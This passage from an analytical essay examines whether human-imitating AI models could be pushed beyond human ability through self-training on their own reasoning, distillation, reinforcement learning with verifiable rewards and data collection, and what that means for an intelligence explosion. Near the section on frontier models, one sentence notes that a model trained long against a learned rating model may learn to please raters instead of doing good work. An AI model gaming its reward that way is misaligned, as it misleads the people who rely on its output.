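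Recorded thoughts are more useful when each one is paired with the action it led to. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) tested this in simulated mazes of nine rooms with locked doors and coloured objects. A hand-written program that can solve every maze supplied a million demonstrations, and the researchers turned its internal plans into sentences such as "open red door to explore". One network learned to produce the sentence and then act on it. Another, of almost identical design, learned only the actions, as in ordinary imitation learning. The first network learned faster and performed better at the end of training, and its lead grew as the mazes became less like those in training.

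The agent still didn't match the program that taught it. When Hu and Clune gave it the program's own thoughts, it was nearly perfect even in the hardest mazes, so it could carry out a good plan but had trouble thinking of one. An earlier version, trained only on perfect thoughts, had never practised recovering from a bad one, and in tests it switched back and forth between wrong plans. If imitators removed every dead end from their records, students trained on them might have the same fault. The owners in the debugging example should leave some mistakes in the records, along with how the team noticed them.

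### Keeping the records that reach the right answer

Checking results is the best reply to the objection about wording. Suppose a model tries approach A on half of its problems and approach B on the other half. A works 60% of the time and B works 20%, so out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed with A and 10 with B. If the owners train the next model only on the successes, it should use A about 75% of the time, and after another round about 90%. The success rate rises from 40% to 50% and then to 56%. Writing "so" or "therefore" doesn't affect success, so selection doesn't change how often the model does it. The model also wrote the records itself, so it doesn't have to learn their phrasing.

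In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built such a loop around GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They showed it ten example questions with written reasoning and had it work through 9,741 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model until it stopped getting better.

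GPT-J's accuracy on new questions rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. It reached only 60.0% when trained on the correct answers without any reasoning. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, reached 73.0% with the same answer-only training, and people score 89%. In the training with reasoning, GPT-J learned only from its earlier version's outputs and the answer key, yet it far surpassed that version. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the loop approximates a simple form of reinforcement learning, so it is no longer pure imitation.

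In the example with two approaches, the success rate can approach 60% but can't pass it, because selection only teaches the model to choose better among approaches it already uses. Zelikman and colleagues ran into a similar limit. Their model learned nothing from questions it never got right, so progress stopped. They then gave it the correct answers to those questions, asked for reasoning that led to them, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had found the answers unaided. This raised accuracy from 68.8% to the final 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

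*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites more recent evidence that asking a model to reason towards a given answer can produce worse teaching material. This is likely because a justification written backwards from the answer, like a published proof, doesn't show how anyone would have found the answer.

### Recovering the thoughts behind ordinary text

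Most intellectual work has no answer key, so Quiet-STaR, a successor to STaR, uses ordinary web text instead. The model writes a short thought before each token, and training favours thoughts that make the following text easier to predict. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, this raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on the everyday questions used for STaR, without training on either test.

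In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out at length the thoughts missing from 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. They split the pages into passages of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini for the background knowledge and reasoning behind each one. They then trained a small model, with 1.1 billion weights, on the pages and thoughts together. For comparison, they trained the same model on other versions of the text, using the same total of 8 billion tokens each time. In the table, MATH is a set of competition problems.

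| What the small model trained on | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of similar pages, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's rewritten versions of the pages, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts in front of each passage | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding thoughts to the pages helped more than supplying about seventeen times as many pages. This supports the critic's claim that ordinary text lacks something a learner needs. But GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than the student, so the result doesn't show that imitators could improve themselves.

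A second experiment comes closer to the critic's proposal. GPT-4o-mini supplied thoughts only for an initial 240 million tokens, and the small model then wrote its own for another 1.9 billion. It wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage and picked one at random, with chances in proportion to

weight = p(thought, passage) ÷ q(thought | passage)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the passage, and q is the probability that it proposes that thought when given the passage. The formula favours simple thoughts that make the passage easy to predict. If two thoughts are equally simple and have the same q, but the passage is four times as probable after the first, the model picks the first thought four times as often as the second. Ruan and colleagues trained a fresh model on the chosen thoughts and used it to write the thoughts for the next round.

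Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off. When the researchers also fine-tuned each model on MATH's practice problems, the gains continued into a fourth round. The models beat others trained on the raw pages with the same amount of compute. Writing more candidates per passage, up to eight, also produced better models, so using more compute to run the model improved the training text, as the critic had hoped.

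Each model surpassed the one that taught it, because the human-written passage served as an independent check on the thoughts. That check rewards thoughts that explain what people wrote, so it seems better suited to recovering human reasoning than to going beyond it. This might be enough for the critic's narrower claim that written-out thought only has to bring imitators up to the level of capable people. But the experiment used a tiny model and mostly mathematical text, and Ruan and colleagues don't show the student overtaking GPT-4o-mini.

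### Students of stronger reasoners

In 2025, several groups trained models on the reasoning of much stronger ones. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples that R1 helped produce. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8%. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6%, and the 7-billion-weight model that Hoogland mentioned scored 55.5%. GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

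The s1 project fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on only 1,000 carefully chosen problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model had solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training, and it solved 17 afterwards when the researchers made it think for longer. Its teacher solved 18. A thousand examples can hardly have taught it much mathematics, so they probably showed it how to use what it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion, that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model draw on its existing knowledge. This may be why s1 succeeded where broad imitation of ChatGPT had failed, since its student model started out stronger and its training examples included the reasoning as well as the answers.

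Models distilled from R1 and Gemini came close to their teachers' performance but did not exceed it. On a plateau, that kind of distillation would mostly reduce the compute needed to run imitators. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so the same compute could run a 7-billion-weight student about five times as fast, or run about five times as many copies. The company would have a larger overhang, but its imitators would be somewhat weaker. The cycle would raise their ability only if the teacher were a team that does better work than its individual members.

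The model that reasons best doesn't always produce the best training data. OpenThoughts, a project that builds open reasoning datasets, found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, than from R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. The style of a record evidently affects how well a student can learn from it, as Kosoy's objection about wording would suggest.

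Researchers have since tried to adapt the written reasoning to the student model. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answer but generates new reasoning for it in the style of the student's own model family. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) has the student attempt the problem first, then uses evidence to correct the attempt before training the student on it. In both methods, much of the text uses phrasing the student would already tend to use, which leaves more of its capacity for learning the reasoning. Imitators that wrote out reasoning to train their own successors would produce such phrasing from the start.

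### Decay over repeated rounds

Models that train on model-written text can get worse from one round to the next. Rare ideas are the most likely to be lost. If one record in 1,000 uses an unusual method, a sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on that sample is unlikely to use the method, so later rounds are unlikely to recover it. Over many rounds, the text becomes increasingly uniform, which researchers call model collapse.

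Selecting by results can speed this up. In the example above, approach B fell from half of all attempts to a tenth in two rounds, even though it might be the only approach that works on the hardest problems. Spare compute helps because it can produce more records, and with 10,000 of them the chance of missing the unusual method falls below one in 20,000. Keeping human text in the mix also helps. Ruan and colleagues suggest that methods that start from real documents may avoid collapse for this reason.

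Errors can also build up. Each question in Zelikman and colleagues' multiple-choice test has five options, so a model can get a fifth of them right by guessing, and some bad reasoning passes the check. When they made the model's attempts more varied to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. In arithmetic, the written steps eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. They got better results with less varied attempts, and they started each round from the original model instead of continuing to train the same one.

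Ruan and colleagues saw a different side effect, in which their models got worse at GSM8K from round to round, though they still beat the models trained on raw pages. They suspected that so much mathematical text had weakened the models' understanding of ordinary English, which GSM8K's word problems require. Fine-tuning on similar problems removed the decline.

In these experiments, students surpassed their teachers only when their work could be checked against something other than the teacher, such as an answer key or a passage by a human author. Some AI research tasks, including debugging and making a program faster, can be checked quickly. But researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether a new learning algorithm works well. If that training takes three months, so does checking a single record, and the cycle has to wait for experiments, as other research does.

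A company could avoid some of the wait by asking imitators to predict the results of thousands of past experiments from its archive, keeping the reasoning behind the correct predictions, and training on that reasoning. This might improve the imitators' judgement from that of an average researcher to that of a good one. But the archive contains only ideas that people have already tried, so it would be least helpful for judging the kind of algorithm that nobody has thought of yet.

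## Reinforcement learning on top of an imitator

Kosoy argues for a plateau on the assumption that copying people is much easier than learning from reward. An untrained learner that is rewarded only for proving a theorem will probably never earn a reward, because random text is almost never a proof. But a company with a good imitator can begin reinforcement learning with that imitator, which already gets some things right.

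### Four correct attempts in 64

The loop that Zelikman and colleagues built around GPT-J learned from correct attempts and discarded the rest. Newer methods learn from both. Suppose an imitator makes 64 attempts to repair a faulty program. An automatic test runs each version, and 4 of them work. A working version scores 1 and a broken one scores 0. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

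push = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so each success gets a push of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. The training program then changes the weights to make the text of the successes more likely and that of the failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. One success counts as much as 15 failures because successes are rare.

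Suppose a model trained to imitate people makes 64 attempts at a repair, and 4 pass a test. If each round of reinforcement learning raises the odds of success by half, about 6 of 64 attempts will pass after one round and about 51 after ten. The model never sees a human repair during this training, and a repair could pass the test even if no person could have written it.

If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average of 0, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore drop out of training, although a model would have to learn from them to extend its range. Some methods instead give every failure a score of −1 without comparing it to the group. A model can then learn which approaches to avoid, but it gets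 no example of one that works.

Spare compute helps when success is rare but possible. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, only about one in 157 groups of 64 attempts will contain a success. A company with enough compute for 10,000 attempts at the problem has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Practice on easier tasks can also make a hard task learnable. Suppose the hard task has ten steps, and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts, far too rarely to learn from. If practice on easier tasks raises each step to 90%, it will complete the whole task 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training builds new abilities this way, by improving the model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve and joining them into longer chains of reasoning.

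Reinforcement learning requires the model to get each step right at least occasionally. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often fails unless the starting model already has a reasonable chance of producing the right answers. It also cites experiments in which language models learned to combine skills they already had, but describes it as unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

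### What reward added in Go and StarCraft

Games provide the clearest evidence that training on reward can make an imitator better than the people it copied. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's training. A network first trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server and learned to predict the human player's next move correctly 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

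The reward-trained network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it started from. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The full AlphaGo program did look ahead, using a network to suggest moves worth examining. The imitation network was better for this than the reward-trained network, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on the single best one. A similar trade-off appears in language models.

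*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from a network that played at random. For each move, a search program used the network to run 1,600 simulations, and usually found a much better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then taught the network to prefer the moves the search had found, which made the next search stronger. The search is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step, with the rules of Go deciding who won each game.

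After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network predicted professionals' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was the better player within a day of starting training. Beyond a certain strength, playing well is a different goal from predicting people's moves, and training on reward optimizes for playing well.

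In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players run an economy and an army in real time, DeepMind again began with imitation. After learning only from human games, its AlphaStar network ranked above about 84% of players. DeepMind then trained it in a league of networks that developed strategies and counter-strategies against one another. This took AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the system as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not clearly surpass the best human players.

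Games suit reward training unusually well. When a network plays itself, one side wins, so training never runs into 64 failures in a row, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner does. Each game also takes little compute, so AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million of them in its first three days. By comparison, an AI company can run far fewer experiments on new learning algorithms.

### One attempt or many

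In language models, researchers disagree about whether reward training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The dispute is largely about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, then for that problem

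pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an imitator, called the base model, solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reward training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.1%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve both problems, while the trained model is certain to solve A and has only a 23% chance of solving B. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve a narrower range of problems.

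Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on hard competition problems. Its success rate on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt, but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 attempts. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A version that another group had reward-trained solved 19, all among those 23.

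A model can get an AIME answer by luck, since the answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They could judge six of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and five of those had at least one valid chain of reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. They concluded that reward training selects among lines of reasoning the base model already has, whereas distillation from a stronger model extended the base model's range.

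Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with Go to the number of possible texts, which is vastly larger than the number of possible moves. A language model can't explore this space at random, so it needs imitation to find any correct answers. But it then mostly tries what people would have tried, and anything far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) became the main counterexample. Its developers continued reward training for much longer than usual, with measures to keep the model's answers varied, and reported that it learned to solve problems its base model could not. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Of the 48 newly solved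 questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

The results varied between tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On a few other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts Wu and colleagues allowed. Long training can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, but in ProRL's case the model lost more of that range than it gained.

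*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such totals hide real learning. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems the model is able to solve, but it makes the model's answers more alike, which can stop it from solving other problems. In the paper's experiment, the model went through the training problems 20 times. The last 15 passes raised its success rate on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt, but lowered it from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

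They also found that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed 256 times. Some of these successes may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average still has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their better evidence comes from a version of the training that concentrated on problems the model rarely or never solved. With this change, the success rate with 256 attempts on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is only three more problems out of 30, and the rate hardly changed on two other hard tests.

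Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained the model on a teacher's written solutions, and then returned to reward training. Averaged over five models, this raised the success rate with 256 attempts 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. The new ideas came from the teacher, though, and on a plateau a team of imitators would have to supply them.

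Two later experiments show how inconsistent the results are. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reward training raised a 14-billion-weight model's score by 2.1 points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a 1-billion-weight model at 13 stages of its reward training. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They still concluded that the model had learned to give its best reasoning first, because classifiers that read its internal states were no better at detecting reasoning mistakes after training than before.

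*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved. It suggests that reward training mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of what that model can do. This fits the evidence well, as well as the arithmetic of 64 attempts, since a model can only build on successes it sometimes has. But the models in these experiments were far smaller than the leading ones, and most were trained briefly on a few thousand problems. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what a large company could achieve with much larger models and much more training.

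The dispute is also partly about how many attempts to allow the base model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce a correct proof, as would random typing. The claim that an answer was "already in the base model" is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. If the base model needs 1,000 attempts and the trained model needs one, the difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to pay for each attempt or can't tell which of the 1,000 answers is right.

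On a plateau with a large compute overhang, a company could use a very large k. If one imitator in 100,000 would find a better learning algorithm in a year's work, a company running 580,000 of them would expect about six to find it. Reward training might lower the odds by making the imitators think alike, just as it made AlphaGo's network worse at suggesting moves for the search. The company could keep some untrained imitators to propose ideas and use reward-trained ones to carry them out. This works only if somebody can recognise the good idea among hundreds of thousands of bad ones.

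### What a yes or no costs

Reward training uses a lot of compute relative to how much the model learns. A model learning to predict text gets a training signal from every token, while a model learning from rewards may have to write 10,000 tokens to get a single yes-or-no score.

If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, each result carries about a third of a bit of information on average, because failure is the expected result. The 64 results together carry about 22 bits, and the model has to write 640,000 tokens to get them. If ordinary text carries about one bit per token, the same amount of it would supply around 30,000 times as much information.

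Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies trends in AI compute, estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a model gets between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of learning to predict text. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because the model has to write more before it receives each score. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same gain as letting the model think 100 times as long.

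Counting bits probably overstates the disadvantage. Much of what a model learns from text is about wording, which was Kosoy's own complaint about imitation, whereas a score measures whether the work succeeded. The s1 project, which used 26 minutes of training, also showed that a capable base model may need very little new information to reason much better.

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, which is what an overhang supplies. The cluster from the earlier example could write 45 trillion tokens in 90 days. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as writing it, so a cluster that did both could handle about 11 trillion. That is enough for 64 attempts at each of about 17 million tasks if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, or about 176,000 tasks if it takes a million. Chen and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems. For short tasks, a company with that much compute would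 probably run out of good problems with reliable checks before it ran out of compute. For tasks as long as a research project, compute could run out first.

### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for results that go beyond what humans have done, because a computer can check a new proof. A proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. It can reward a model for a correct proof without an answer key, so the model can train on problems that no person has solved.

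In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can't be, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that results without them could contain errors.

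A Lean proof makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that nobody has proved it before. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need ordinary refereeing, which is slow. The number 722 is therefore weak evidence of how many of the results are new and correct.

If even a modest share of the manuscripts hold up, they are strong evidence against the idea that a language model can only blend recorded human answers, but weaker evidence that reward training has taken a model beyond human ability. Mathematicians leave many questions open because they lack the time, and many tireless copies of a competent mathematician could settle some of those without being cleverer than one. A proof of a theorem that specialists had tried and failed to prove for years would be stronger evidence. The manuscripts also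 don't show how much reward training contributed, compared with a larger base model or longer thinking.

### Whether frontier models are still imitators

The leading models of 2026 still count as imitators in the sense that they learned languages, facts and most methods of reasoning by predicting human text. If Yue and colleagues are right, reward training mainly taught them to make good use of what they had already learned. One AI researcher who believes that most of the models' ability still comes from imitation concedes that he has not defined "most". Another guessed in 2024 that reward training on code improved models about as much as two to three times more compute would, but said he was extremely unsure. Companies have since built product lines around reward-trained reasoning, so that guess is probably out of date.

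In mathematics and programming, the score does not limit these models to human level, and they can keep improving as long as some of their attempts succeed. A plateau like Kosoy's is therefore unlikely to be at the same level in every field. The leading models are better described as imitators that reward training has pushed much further beyond imitation in some fields than in others.

Reinforcement learning has taken imitation-trained models furthest in fields where their work can be checked easily and reliably. Tests can show whether a program works, and the proof checker Lean can verify a proof. For a business plan or an essay, a company can train a second model to predict how people would rate the work, and use its ratings as the reward. The second model imitates human judgement, but it can still raise the standard of the work, because people often recognise a better plan than they could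 have written. However, it can't reliably reward a plan whose merits its human raters would have missed, and a model that trains against it for long enough may learn to please the raters instead of planning well.

Human mathematicians made progress for centuries without a proof assistant by judging whether an argument was sound and an idea worth pursuing. An AI that could train on its own judgement would not need a separate check for every field. Until then, existing checks may be enough to shorten the plateau, since AI research is partly programming and mathematics. Reward-trained imitators could do those parts faster and better than people while remaining no better than a competent researcher at choosing which algorithm to try.

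## Limits from data and from the length of coherent work

Choosing which algorithm to try also leaves fewer records to imitate than any other part of AI research. Researchers publish the experiments that worked and seldom explain why they dropped the others. Kosoy thought a shortage of records might prolong the plateau even with plentiful compute, because there could be enough data to imitate an average worker well before there was enough to imitate a competent AI researcher. She also suspected that an imitator needs more data the longer it has to work coherently. Extra chips don't directly remove either limit, because they can't produce more records of people.

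### Records of good researchers

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may have too little text (quantity), demonstrations of a skill that aren't good enough (quality), or no demonstrations of a skill at all (coverage). In AI research, coverage is probably the worst shortage, because code is abundant but much less data demonstrates good judgement about what to investigate.

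Despite its title, the article acknowledges that such gaps might significantly delay the automation of AI research. What a model learns from reward still carries over poorly to other tasks. If that continues, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. The article's optimistic argument applies to a later stage, when AI can already do the research, so it doesn't answer Kosoy's worry about how long it will take to reach that stage.

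Records of ordinary researchers should be fairly easy to collect. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in one occupation could supply 300 years of experience in four months by recording their screens and wearing cameras. The leading AI companies already employ several times that many people. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. At that rate, a year of work by 1,000 experts would cost $300 million, about 1% of the cost of renting a million H100s for a year at $3 an hour each.

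Data from the best researchers would be scarcer. If only 20 people have the judgement that a company wants to copy, recording them for four months yields less than seven years of experience. A doctoral student working beside one good supervisor can learn a lot about judgement in less time than that, but Forethought estimates that language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times more text than a person ever processes. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of a teenager learning to drive, which takes about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

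A model pretrained on a large amount of text may need far fewer examples, as s1 did. But s1's examples probably trained it to use knowledge it already had, and pretraining text contains little record of the best researchers' judgement.

Kosoy may also have the order of events backwards. Much office work happens in meetings and phone calls that nobody writes down, whereas AI researchers work mostly in code and text, and their employers own the logs of every experiment they ran. AI companies are also trying hard to automate their own research. The first human-level imitators may therefore be better at AI research than at many ordinary jobs. If so, a general shortage of researchers' records would not prolong the plateau, but a shortage of the best researchers' records still could if finding the better algorithm takes someone of their ability.

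### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Forethought's main argument starts at what it calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought expects AIs at that point to be faster, more numerous and better read than people, but worse at learning from small amounts of data. They would be close to a workforce of human-level imitators, although they could reach parity as a group while each was still weaker than a person at some tasks.

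One problem Forethought expects after parity is a human-quality ceiling, roughly the quality of the best data that a company can easily derive from human experts or their work. Up to the ceiling, a company can improve its data by discarding poor text, hiring better experts or turning existing software into exercises. Above it, no better human examples exist, so AI has to construct better data, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and keeping the result. Forethought thinks this is possible, partly because setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving one. But constructing data takes more compute and effort than copying an expert.

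The other problem, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax, is that AI may struggle with new techniques that nobody has written about. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, a few papers by the inventors won't be enough while models need so many examples to learn. AI that had matched human researchers on the old methods might then fall behind them on its own inventions. The company could reduce the problem by generating a large and varied body of text about the new technique, or by improving how its models learn. It could also avoid unfamiliar ideas, but would then miss some of the best ones.

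If Kosoy is right, this tax would apply to imitators in full, because they have copied what people know about existing methods but not people's ability to learn new ones. If the better algorithm is several inventions away, each invention takes the imitators further from the work they were trained to copy, which lengthens the plateau. The tax should matter less once the better algorithm is found, because an AI that learns from a few examples, as people do, doesn't need a million tutorials on its own algorithm. Forethought agrees that the problem disappears once training is about as efficient as human learning.

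Forethought concludes that both problems would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In its example, AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the shortage of data makes each step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second six weeks. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, but the second step is still much shorter than the first. Forethought would be surprised if the slowdowns more than doubled the total time, but it gives no calculation to support this judgement.

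### Whether the handicap is equal at every step

The conclusion about acceleration rests on the premise that missing human data makes each step harder by roughly the same amount. We can check how much depends on this by writing the length of each step as

time for a step = handicap × time the step would take with plentiful data

Progress accelerates as long as the handicap grows by a smaller factor than the time a step would take with plentiful data shrinks. In Forethought's example, that time falls from four months to one. Even if the handicap tripled between the two steps, from 1.5 to 4.5, the steps would take 6 and 4.5 months, so progress would still accelerate.

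A weaker acceleration is much easier to cancel. If r, the return to research effort, is 2, each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 29% less time than the one before, and the handicap would have to grow by 41% per doubling to cancel the acceleration. If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, each doubling takes only about 4% less time, and a handicap that grew by 5% per doubling would be enough. Forethought's conclusion is therefore safe if r is well above 1 but becomes fragile as r approaches 1.

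The handicap would probably grow at first. Forethought expects human experts to keep helping with demonstrations and tests until fairly late in the intelligence explosion, so early steps would get help that later ones lack. Existing human writing should also lose its value gradually. An AI trying to modify the transformer can still use most of what people have written about transformers, while one trying to replace it can use less. Experts can probably recognise work slightly better than their own, but they may be unable to judge work far beyond it.

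All these effects end once human data and human help are no longer useful, because losing them can't increase the handicap any further. The effects could delay the acceleration for a few steps but not prevent it permanently. However, the first steps above human level matter most for the plateau, and equality is least plausible there.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Overcoming the tax means finding better ways to learn, which also help with the next new technique. Human researchers also have to learn each new technique without years of experience in it, whereas AI could read everything written about it and practise it in thousands of copies at once. Forethought also considers a model in which data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Recent progress would then already include the slowdown, and progress might speed up after passing the ceiling. As evidence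 that the effect is small, Forethought notes that data has been approaching human quality in many areas, plausibly without any slowdown in software progress, but progress could still slow once AI is working above the ceiling.

A reader of the article objected that an accelerating explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Good judgement about research depends on recent results, so someone who learns slowly from new evidence will fall behind as the field moves. This objection applies particularly well to imitators. If it is right, they could not rely on an explosion to produce the efficient learning algorithm, because they would need the algorithm to start one. They would have to find it at whatever pace their existing judgement allowed.

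Data matters again at the end of the interval, because superintelligence has to exceed people in practically every field. Forethought answers the kind of objection Reed raised by arguing that learning algorithms transfer well to new work, even though trained networks transfer badly. For example, the same algorithm can learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. If an algorithm learned as efficiently as people do, a few months of recordings from each occupation might be enough. Forethought guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, though some companies may refuse to hand over the data that gives them their advantage. These estimates assume the new algorithm already exists, so they are little help in estimating how long imitators would take to find it.

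### Why longer work may need more data

Kosoy's argument about length starts from events that affect a person's work but don't appear in the record of it. Suppose a researcher drops a project. She may have reasoned that it would fail, her manager may have cut the budget, or a rival may have published first, but the record shows only that she stopped. The learner can represent her mind but not the outside world, so realizability fails for the part of the record that outside events affected. The learner has to treat those events as noise and average them out over many records.

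The amount of averaging depends on the mixing time, which is how long a process's starting point continues to affect it. A year of daily weather observations would contain 365 separate pieces of evidence about the climate if each day's weather were independent of the day before, but only about 12 if wet and dry spells lasted a month. Kosoy pointed out that all the known proofs that learners of this kind succeed without realizability require the influence of the past to fade, and that the learners need more data when the mixing time is longer. She expected the length of an episode to set the mixing time in records of human work.

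Forethought's 300 years of recordings would contain about 3.6 million ten-minute tasks but only 600 six-month projects. Because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, averaging would leave about 0.05% of the noise in a single episode for the short tasks and 4% for the long projects, some 80 times as much. An imitator might therefore automate work that comes in short pieces and still fail at a research project. Kosoy added that the problem is worse in research, because progress by definition leads to situations outside the records.

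Better records would weaken this argument. If the record includes the email in which the manager cut the budget, the learner can connect the cut to what followed and has less noise to average out. Kosoy made an exception for training directly on a brain's inputs and outputs, and a recording of everything a researcher reads, hears and writes would capture some of these. A six-month project also consists of thousands of decisions by the same mind. If the learner can infer something about that mind from each decision, 600 projects may contain far more evidence than 600 observations.

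### How mistakes accumulate in an imitator

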